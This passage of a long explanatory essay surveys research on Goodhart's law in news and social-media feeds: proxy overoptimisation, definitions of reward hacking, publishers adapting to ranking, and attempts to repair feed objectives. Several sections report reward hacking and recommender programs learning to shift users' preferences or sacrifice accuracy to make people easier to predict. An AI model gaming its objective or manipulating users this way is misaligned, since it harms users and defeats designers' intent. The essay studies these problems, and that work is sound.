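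El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how selective a system can safely be. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of M is useless, and strong when it is harmful. If G has an upper limit and the error follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution like the one above), harm can begin once the system selects a fraction of items smaller than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G. With a correlation of 0.9, the system should select at least about the top half of items. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If G and the error are both normal, however, their formula implies that M with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the system selects about one item in 50 billion.

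*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the contrast in the table. Suppose the error is independent of G. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's, raising the threshold on M eventually brings the average G of the selected items back to the average for all items. If the error's tail is light enough and G has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average G without limit. The paper's name for the first case, "catastrophic Goodhart", is a little misleading, because the system ends up no worse than if it had not optimised at all.

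Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. Light tails should make overoptimisation less likely, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured it in such models. Kwa and colleagues think it still occurs probably because the errors are not independent of the true value.

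One of their examples shows how this can happen without heavy tails. In it, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad items, but for items whose G lies between −1 and 1, its errors are normally distributed with mean zero. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre items, since only they can get a large boost from error. Something similar seems likely in a feed. A headline gets extra clicks by withholding the story, and an article with little in it has the most to gain from such a headline.

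El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when G and the error depend on each other, pushing M upwards can drive the average G towards minus infinity. This can happen if the error has its heaviest tail where G is worst, even though the error averages zero at every level of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi found another case in which G falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A light tail is therefore not enough to make optimisation safe under such dependence.

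El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender that offers a user one item after another and asks whether the next should be higher or lower on some scale. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but what they ask for drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure used to compare candidate recommenders underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, which differed only in how sharply they adjusted to each answer, the measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8. The candidate with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They say that this toy example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate well with the goal and still give its highest score to a candidate that does very badly on that goal.

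### When goods compete for the same attention

So far the gap has come from errors in measuring a single quantity. But designers usually want several things and measure only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the things they don't measure.

In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people are better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and a machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it can.

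Their example is a feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

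Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the feed starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The model doesn't fix the route the machine takes, but it could go like this:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
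| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the starting feed neglected revenue and engagement. The total reaches its highest possible value at (5, 5, 5, 5). After that, the machine is overoptimising. In the final step, it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, worth 2, to raise the proxy by 0.14.

The turning point depends on sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for the benefit from an attribute per unit of the resource it uses. In this example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6 and the other two have 1/12, so moving attention towards the proxy gains more than it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point each further transfer does net harm.

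They prove two theorems about this model:

1. If the machine settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.
2. Choose any level of benefit, however low. If a missing attribute can fall far enough, then fully optimising the proxy will push the total benefit below that level. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation.

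The first theorem doesn't imply harm, since a missing attribute might matter very little or still be acceptable at its minimum. The second does, but only if the possible states that reach any given level of benefit form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical conditions, ensure compactness. Without it, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without causing the loss.

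The result in the feed example depends heavily on the minimum. If diversity and well-being can't fall below 4, the machine ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a total of 19.7. This is slightly below the peak but better than the starting point, so the site would be right to optimise its incomplete proxy. Aftenposten's editors provide some similar protection by placing the first four articles themselves.

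Freezing the missing attributes also works. If diversity and well-being stay at 6, the machine can raise the other two to at most about 3.7 each, for a total of 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that overoptimisation can't happen under this restriction if the proxy values its own attributes correctly. They acknowledge that it is hard to stop a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the model, people can also solve the problem by continuing to update the proxy as the state changes.

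### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

Designers might hope for a proxy that leaves things out but can never mislead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies (rules for how a system behaves), the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true objective.

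This test is much stricter than it may seem, because a policy can involve chance. Suppose three articles are worth 10, 9 and 0 to readers, and the proxy scores them 10, 2 and 0, which puts them in the right order. One site always shows the second article, and another tosses a coin to show either the first or the third. The coin-tossing site has the higher average proxy score, 5 against 2, but the other site is worth more to readers, 9 against an average of 5.

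Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can use every possible policy, including random ones, then an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. Ruling out policies that score poorly on the proxy doesn't help. But for any finite list of policies, there is usually an unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true objective.

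They illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy if together they matter less than any single detail it includes.

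A hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. In the three-article example, a site that fully maximised the proxy would always show the first article, which is also the best for readers. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this kind of reason. It counts every disagreement between the two rankings, including ones a learning system would be unlikely to encounter.

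*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what designers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a worse result on the true objective than that policy did. Optimising the heavy-tailed proxy in the earlier table would not count as reward hacking under this definition, since G never falls below its starting average of 0, even though most of the optimisation failed to raise G.

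### Where the true objective turns down

None of this explains why G so often rises first. Karwowski and colleagues, who saw the true reward drop in some of their toy worlds, offer a geometric explanation.

We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and all the possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction through this solid, and a policy's reward is higher the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them.

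Suppose learning starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, every step also increases the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and can't continue straight. Turning to follow the face can still increase the proxy, but it may reduce the true reward.

For example, suppose the true reward lies 50° to the left of the proxy, and a face turns the path 45° to the right. The path is now at 95° to the true reward, so the true reward falls, while the proxy still rises at 71% of its earlier rate. If the face had turned the path 45° to the left, both would have kept rising. Each new face slows the proxy's rise further and may turn the path away from the true reward, so the true reward is more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards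 is small.

This leads to a rule for when to stop. The designers don't know the direction of the true reward, but they may be able to put an upper limit, θ, on its angle from the proxy. They should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{rate of gain with no face in the way})$$

If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so designers should stop optimising once the proxy is rising at less than half its unobstructed rate. When the proxy is less reliable, θ is larger and they should stop earlier. At 60°, for example, they should stop once the rate falls below 87% of the unobstructed rate.

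The rule prevented a drop in every experiment. But it is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most would have kept rising. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It also needs a correct θ, because if the true reward lies further from the proxy than the designers believed, the result can be as bad as not stopping early. Designers can estimate θ if they can occasionally measure the true objective, for instance by asking experts, but otherwise they are mostly guessing.

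### Do these results assume what they prove?

A sceptic could object that these bad outcomes follow too easily from the model's assumptions, which are that the proxy leaves out something valuable, that the valuable thing competes with the proxy for resources, and that the machine never stops optimising.

The objection is partly right, since no theorem can show that a particular feed harms its users. But some of the results are less obvious than the objection implies. Few people would guess that the proxy with the higher correlation could be the worse one to maximise, or that a proxy could rank every article correctly and still be hackable. The theorems also give conditions under which optimisation is harmless, so we can check their assumptions against real systems one at a time.

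Real feeds clearly meet some of the assumptions. Attention and screen space are limited, and nobody has a measure that includes everything users and the public care about. Errors also probably depend on quality, as with the misleading thumbnails that once raised YouTube's click counts.

Other assumptions are more doubtful. Goods compete only once a system is using its resources fully, which fits the advice in Google's rules for engineers that the choice of proxy matters little at first. Diversity and well-being may not be able to fall without limit, because users can leave and editors can step in. The second theorem assumes a fixed proxy, but companies change theirs. Nobody seems to know how heavy the tails are in a real feed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that power laws are common in networks and economic data, and suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users could create them.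 Kwa and colleagues tested only two reward models and no feeds.

Optimisation pressure also varies enormously between systems. A feed that ranks a few hundred candidate posts searches a small set, though millions of people may be trying to get their posts into it. At the opposite extreme, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than a policy chosen with no information, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

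A robot with random controls would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot pursuing a slightly wrong objective could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can give results that are both safe and valuable. Their proof assumes, among other things, that nearly everything an agent would bring about by pursuing an arbitrary objective is close to worthless. That may be reasonable for a machine that can reshape the world, but it is a poor fit for a program that can only reorder posts.

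So it can be reasonable to maximise a proxy when there are few options, when the errors are small and unrelated to quality, or when something else protects the valuable things the proxy leaves out. A site can partly check whether it has gone too far by surveying readers about articles in the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% by predicted clicks, then comparing the average answers. The averages matter more than the correlation between predicted clicks and answers within each group, which would fall even in the benign case. If readers value the top 0.1% less than the top 1%, the site is already overoptimising, at least judging by what readers say.

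## How users and publishers change when clicks are rewarded

In the calculations about picking the best of a thousand articles, the articles and readers were fixed. On a real site, both change in response to what the site shows, whereas a dictation program rarely changes what people say.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a news site's model gives a reader a 10% chance of clicking on each crime story and a 9% chance for each gardening story. The crime estimate is correct, but the reader would actually click on 12% of gardening stories. The reader has seen too few of them for the model's estimate to be accurate.

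1. The ranking rule fills the reader's pages with crime, 100 stories in a week.
2. The reader clicks on ten of them. The log gains 100 records about crime and none about gardening.
3. The model trains on the log. The new records confirm its estimate for crime and leave its estimate for gardening at 9%.
4. The reader has now read ten crime stories and may have become more interested in crime.
5. The editors see that crime brought in the clicks, so they commission more of it.
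6. The next week, the site ranks a different stock of articles for a slightly different reader, using a model that its own choices helped to train.

Testing on the log would not reveal the mistake about gardening. Platforms therefore also show people things outside their usual range. TikTok is notable for this, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows that a small amount of new data can have a large effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a spring 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random group of users until one had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 100,000 users from this group, 18.5% received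 a reminder, compared with 2.3% of 100,000 users outside it.

The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and that these people's response to the reminders gave the algorithm evidence to recommend more of it. The effect is surprisingly large for a clip of under thirty seconds, but a change in later recommendations explains its persistence better than the clip's novelty does.

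Annoyance can also drive the loop. Epstein and colleagues found that X promoted posts at odds with users' values, possibly because people reply to posts they dislike. In 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Ziv Epstein says the algorithm learns from these rare but strong reactions and shows people more of the same. According to the report, X's former product head Nikita Bier said the company has since cut recommendations of such "rage bait" by a factor of about ten.

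### Headlines, tone and length

Publishers can adapt to a platform's formula without knowing it, because they can see which of their posts do well. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages, so people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone.

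Rewarding clicks gives publishers a reason to write more negative headlines. *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023) describes research by Robertson and colleagues, who found in data from the website Upworthy that negative wording attracted more readers. According to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, a study by Nickl and colleagues found that over roughly two decades, news headlines became more like Upworthy's on most of the features it measured. The German science news service idw says that headlines also grew longer and more negative, at outlets of every journalistic quality. But it lists several possible causes, including cheaper online production and a general change in style, so the trend alone is not enough to conclude that ranking was responsible.

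A sudden change in a ranking formula is better evidence. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in its feed, after testing lower weights for comments and shares on political posts. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) used this change to study American newspapers, which often give the same article different headlines in print and online. Shen scored each headline's political slant by how often Democrats and Republicans in Congress use its phrases, then measured the gap between the print and online scores.

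Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with about a 0.71-point larger gap between the print and online versions. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41 points. Average views per Facebook post in the sample fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, but the share of viewers who engaged with a post hardly changed. This suggests that readers' tastes had stayed the same and that the newspapers were responding to a change in what the platform promoted.

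The emotional tone of the headlines did not change, so this case does not show that ranking makes news angrier. The slant score is also crude. It rates one New York Times headline as strongly slanted because of the phrase "Repeal the Affordable Care Act", but rates the print version, which has "Dismantling the Care Act", as neutral. Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, but that figure relies on a detailed model of readers, outlets and Facebook, so it is weaker evidence than the change within three weeks.

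At the time of Narayanan's 2023 essay, videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok, although the company had dropped its limit on length. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong sign of interest, and people are more likely to finish a short one. Narayanan suggests that this may have encouraged creators to keep videos short.

Some publishers adapt deliberately, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Narayanan cites a former social media producer who said that Fox News posted divisive material to draw comments. Facebook's ranking gave points for comments, so such posts would have done well.

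Rewarding clicks can also encourage good work, since people click on good articles. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement by investing in both quality and tricks. The two tend to rise together in the model, as they do in data from Twitter. But users in the model can end up worse off than if the platform recommended items at random, which would give creators no reason to invest in either quality or tricks.

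### Why a short test misses the change

Platforms usually compare two rankings by giving each to a random group of users for a few weeks. Suppose a site could measure the value of a visit to its readers, and that publishers would respond to a click ranking by writing more clickbait. With invented figures:

| | Today's articles | Articles written for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 10 | 7 |
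| Click ranking | 9 | 6 |

A test today would show that readers lose 1 point per visit under the click ranking, and a test after publishers had adapted would show the same loss. But moving the whole site to the click ranking lowers the readers' score from 10 to 6, a loss of 4 points. Neither test can detect the other 3 points, because both groups in each test choose from the same articles.

A small test also gives publishers little reason to change anything. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes this problem at Kwai, a short-video platform with over 10 million creators. An ordinary test cannot measure how a ranking affects creators, because both groups of users see videos from the same creators. Kwai therefore divided creators as well as users between the groups. This helps, though creators in one group can still copy what works in the other.

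Changes in the audience can also make tests misleading. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) points out that a test of a new algorithm begins with the mix of users that the old one produced. If the new algorithm would slowly drive some of them away and attract others, a short test measures its effect on a different mix of users from the one it would eventually have. A longer test would catch some of this, but Narayanan argues that even a test lasting years would miss harm to society as a whole, because that harm would affect both the users who got the new algorithm and those who didn't.

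The Twitter experiment described earlier has the same limit. Both of its feeds drew on tweets by people who had spent years learning what Twitter's ranking rewarded, so comparing the feeds does not measure any effect the ranking had on what people wrote.

### Russell's argument about predictable people

Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that the best way to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote his claim that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", by which he means the user's mind. The argument needs four premises:

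1. The system gets credit for later clicks that its present choices help to cause.
2. A more predictable person produces more clicks.
3. What the system shows can make a person more predictable.
4. The learning method can detect this effect among everything else that influences clicks.

The second premise is often true. Suppose a reader wants either politics or sport on each visit, and clicks on 20% of posts about the wanted topic and none about the other. If each topic is equally likely, the system picks the right one half the time and gets clicks on 10% of its posts. If the reader wants politics on 90% of visits, the system can always show politics and get clicks on 18%. But predictability doesn't guarantee clicks, because a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. That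 is a separate empirical claim, and the argument could work without it.

For the third premise, Ashton and Franklin point to evidence that people come to like things they see often. They also cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers, and many participants then changed their views to match. So other people and machines can influence preferences, at least in the laboratory. Whether a feed can push preferences in a chosen direction for long is much less certain.

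### Which systems gain by changing people

The first and fourth premises depend on how a company trains and selects its algorithms. If a model is trained only to predict the next click, its loss doesn't depend on what users do later, so training doesn't reward it for changing them. Such a model can still change users as a side effect. Ashton and Franklin argue that a narrow selection of content makes users more alike, and therefore easier to predict, even if nobody intended this.

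Reinforcement learning over a long horizon adds up rewards across many steps, whereas a next-click system counts only the next click. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the reader's interests unchanged, so that 20 visits with such posts earn 2 clicks on average. Another has only a 6% chance today but changes the reader's interests, raising the chance to 12% on each of the next 19 visits, for an average of 2.34 clicks in total. A system that maximises the total therefore shows the second post, although a next-click system would show the first.

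*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to shift simulated users' preferences through its recommendations. Commercial recommender systems also use reinforcement learning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, mention work by YouTube and Meta among the notable examples.

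Product tests can reward longer-term effects on users even when every model is optimised only for the next click. Suppose a company tries fifty versions of its feed, runs each for a month, and keeps the one with the most engagement. If one version happens to change people so that they click more in the third and fourth weeks, the company is more likely to keep it, even if nobody notices why it won.

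#### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies an automated version of this selection. A program can improve its accuracy either by predicting better or by changing the people whose behaviour it predicts. The paper calls the incentive to change people hidden if the program behaves as though it didn't exist, and warns that a change to the training method can make the program start acting on it.

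In the researchers' simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Programs trained with an ordinary learning algorithm almost never did this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains many copies of the program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make a bad guess at one step to make the next step easier.

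They also simulated a news recommender in which seeing a topic raises a user's interest in it, and users visit more or less often depending on whether they like the top article. The outer loop, which selects among programs, raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and once accuracy exceeded 60%, it produced larger changes than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The simulation was designed so that users would change anyway, but selection among programs increased the change.

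Giving no weight to future rewards does not always make a program short-sighted. In another test, a program with this setting still sacrificed immediate reward to increase later rewards in three of five runs. Its consecutive actions tended to be the same, so it credited its current action with rewards that its previous one had earned. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news simulation.

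#### Putting a price on changing people

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would change people before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under a new algorithm. Then they reward the algorithm for choosing items that would also appeal to the user as they were at the start and as they would have become with random recommendations.

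The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up. The table shows the total value of the chosen items to each version of the user.

| Recommender | User as changed by the system | User at the start | User after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

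Long-horizon learning produced the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, to a little below the level of the short-horizon system. Results were almost as good when the algorithm trained on the estimated model instead of the simulated users themselves.

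The researchers had made users' choices less random at certain tastes, so the algorithm could gain by shifting users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that real platforms may not offer this opportunity. The penalty also discourages any move away from a user's starting preferences, even a welcome one. Few people would want an algorithm to prevent someone from discovering astronomy through a feed and loving it.

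### How much of this happens to real people?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Sceptics of Russell's argument can also point out that changing people is a slow and uncertain way to get clicks, and that showing them what they already like is much easier. In the example of the two posts, the system has to give up 40% of today's clicks for a later gain, which it must distinguish from changes in clicks that have other causes.

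An extreme political post may also get plenty of clicks today, and a next-click model would then promote it whether or not it changed anyone. A feed full of such posts therefore doesn't show that the algorithm has learned to change people. Narayanan attributes the low engagement rates on most platforms to people being hard to predict. That counts against any strong version of Russell's claim, although people might have been even harder to predict without the algorithms.

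*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

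*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised rankings with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme items. In a seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues also found lasting changes in behaviour. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Feeds can evidently influence people, but becoming more conservative is different from becoming more predictable. People can also change their views on current events because they have learned something, without changing their underlying values.

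People's behaviour can change without their tastes changing. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models people who have fixed preferences but discover them only by trying things. Their choices shift as they learn, which from outside looks as if the feed had changed their tastes. The platform learns too, and Luo and colleagues interpret the sleep reminders as an algorithm finding a demand that already existed. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether a system is serving its users well or has changed them into people who are easy to serve.

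An experiment might still separate the two. A platform could give one group a feed trained on the next click and another a feed trained on months of engagement, and run both for a year. It could then show everyone the same random selection of posts and train a fresh model on an equal number of clicks from each group. If Russell is right, the model should predict the second group's clicks better.

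## Attempts to repair the objective of a feed

A platform can change its feed's objective without establishing whether the feed changes people. Much of the public evidence about such changes comes from a one-day workshop where 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute compared what they knew. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents the participants' conclusions alongside leaked documents, company posts and published studies.

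A company that runs a feed sets objectives at four levels. It sets goals for the whole business, such as the number of daily users. It judges teams over six to twelve months, decides whether to launch each change after a test of a week or two, and chooses the weights in the ranking rule. A repair to the ranking rule can therefore fail because of a decision at another level. Facebook's staff met this problem when they proposed weakening the boost for reshares, because Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it substantially reduced "meaningful social interaction".

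### Adding more signals

The simplest repair is to add more predictions to a weighted sum. This helps when the signals are misleading in different cases. For example, clicks overstate the value of an article with a misleading headline, but viewing time overstates it much less because people leave.

Suppose that each signal equals the true value plus an error, and that the true value and the error each have a variance of 1, as in the earlier calculations. One signal then has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value. The average of ten signals has a correlation of 0.95 if their errors are independent. But if half of each error's variance is common to all ten, the correlation is only 0.80, and adding more signals of the same kind cannot raise it above 0.82. The signals in a feed probably share many errors, since a political quarrel can increase comments, reshares and viewing time at once.

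Platforms also have to choose the weights. They often want the weights that keep the most users in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to estimate them. An experiment has to be large and long to detect one weight's effect on retention, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot may differ from other users in ways the records don't show.

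The workshop participants agreed that actions requiring more time, effort or intent tend to be better signs that someone will keep using a platform. A bookmark or a long comment is usually a better sign than a like. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also separates clear signals from ambiguous ones. A long comment takes effort, but it is ambiguous because its writer may be furious.

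### Asking people about posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. A platform asks a small random sample of users something like "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model on the answers. The model predicts how each user would answer about each post, just as a click model predicts clicks. Random sampling helps keep the small share of users who produce most of the clicks and comments from dominating the answers, and makes it hard for people to promote a post by volunteering answers.

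In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Surveys can also show whether a platform has pushed engagement too far. Facebook found that people were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" and more likely to call them bad, especially for the top 1% or 2% of posts by reach. This pattern is consistent with overoptimisation, although a post's reach depends on more than its ranking score.

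But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed a bell curve, picking the best of 500 posts by prediction would improve the average answer by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 if the platform knew every answer in advance. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because a person's answer can depend on their mood.

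Survey answers are also proxies, even if stated preferences are the right goal. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Platforms that use five-point scales find it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that it does little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has tried to fix this with a scale that has one option below "good" and three above it, up to "absolutely outstanding".

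These weaknesses matter more once the survey becomes a target. Suppose 95% of readers say that a gallery of puppies was worth their time, though it gave them only a moment's pleasure. Only 80% say the same of an investigation into a hospital, because some find it too long, but the rest value it highly. Ranking by the predicted share of yes answers puts the puppies first. It counts every yes equally, as ranking by clicks does with clicks.

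If a feed ranks posts higher when it predicts that users will call them "inspiring", publishers have a reason to produce more stories with uplifting endings. The company can also look for a survey question whose answers match its existing quality measures. Several platforms have experimented with wording to find such questions, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" partly for this reason. Such a question may improve the feed, but agreement that the company selected for is weak evidence that users share its idea of quality.

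Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point.

### Using a rare signal to interpret common ones

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) infer what common user actions mean from a rare one that they trust. They applied the method at Twitter, to notifications that recommended tweets. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody does this to a tweet they value. They call this action the anchor. The method treats whether the user values the tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimates it from everything the user did.

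A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications and users value half of them. (The researchers also assumed one half, and say this choice mainly affects the scale of the results.) Users press the button 100 times, always on notifications they don't value, so the press rate for those 5,000 notifications is 2%.

Users clicked on 1,500 of the notifications and pressed the button on 45 of these, or 3%. If clicking had no effect on pressing, dividing 3% by 2% would give the share of clicked notifications that users didn't value, but the result is 150%, which is impossible. The calculation fails because people often click to find out what a notification is about and only then press the button. The simplest model in the paper left out such links between actions, and almost all its estimates were below zero.

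The remedy is to let the press rate depend on whether the user clicked. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them. If people click on 10% of unvalued notifications, 500 of the 1,500 clicked ones were unvalued. Dividing the 45 presses by 500 gives a press rate of 9% for notifications that users clicked on but didn't value.

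Suppose users retweeted 200 of the tweets they had clicked on and pressed the button for one of them, a rate of 0.5%. Dividing 0.5% by 9% suggests that about 6% of the retweeted tweets were unvalued. There is therefore a 94% chance that a user valued a tweet they retweeted, compared with 67% for a tweet they clicked on.

The real model covered more than a dozen actions and used three days of data from millions of users. The table gives some of its estimates of the probability that a user valued a tweet, given one action. Without any information, the probability is 0.5.

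| Action | Ignoring links between actions | Ignoring that people click before pressing the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The full model also learned relationships that an ordinary weighted sum can't express. If someone opened the app from a notification and then stayed a long time, the probability of value was 0.906, compared with only 0.641 if they were already in the app when they clicked, presumably because they might have stayed anyway.

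The estimate for replies calls for caution. The model treats a reply as strong evidence of value, but the paper mentions that people reply to things that anger them, and Epstein and colleagues later found almost no correlation between people's values and the posts they replied to on X. The two studies looked at different things (notifications and feeds), but the anchor still sets a rather low standard for value. Someone who can't resist an argument may never press "See less often", so the anchor can't reveal that they would be better off without the argument.

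The assumption about random notifications is also crude. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that people may click more on notifications chosen by an algorithm simply because Twitter had optimised that algorithm for clicks. They checked whether the estimates were plausible and also suggested comparing them with survey answers. They did not report whether users were better off with notifications chosen this way.

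Facebook tested a simpler use of rare negative feedback, according to documents from 2022. It trained a model to predict dislike from actions such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and added the predictions to its ranking. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But such feedback can become unreliable once it affects what other people see. Twitter users have reported tweets and accounts to benefit themselves or a cause, and some platforms now limit how much such actions count.

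### Scoring quality and agreement

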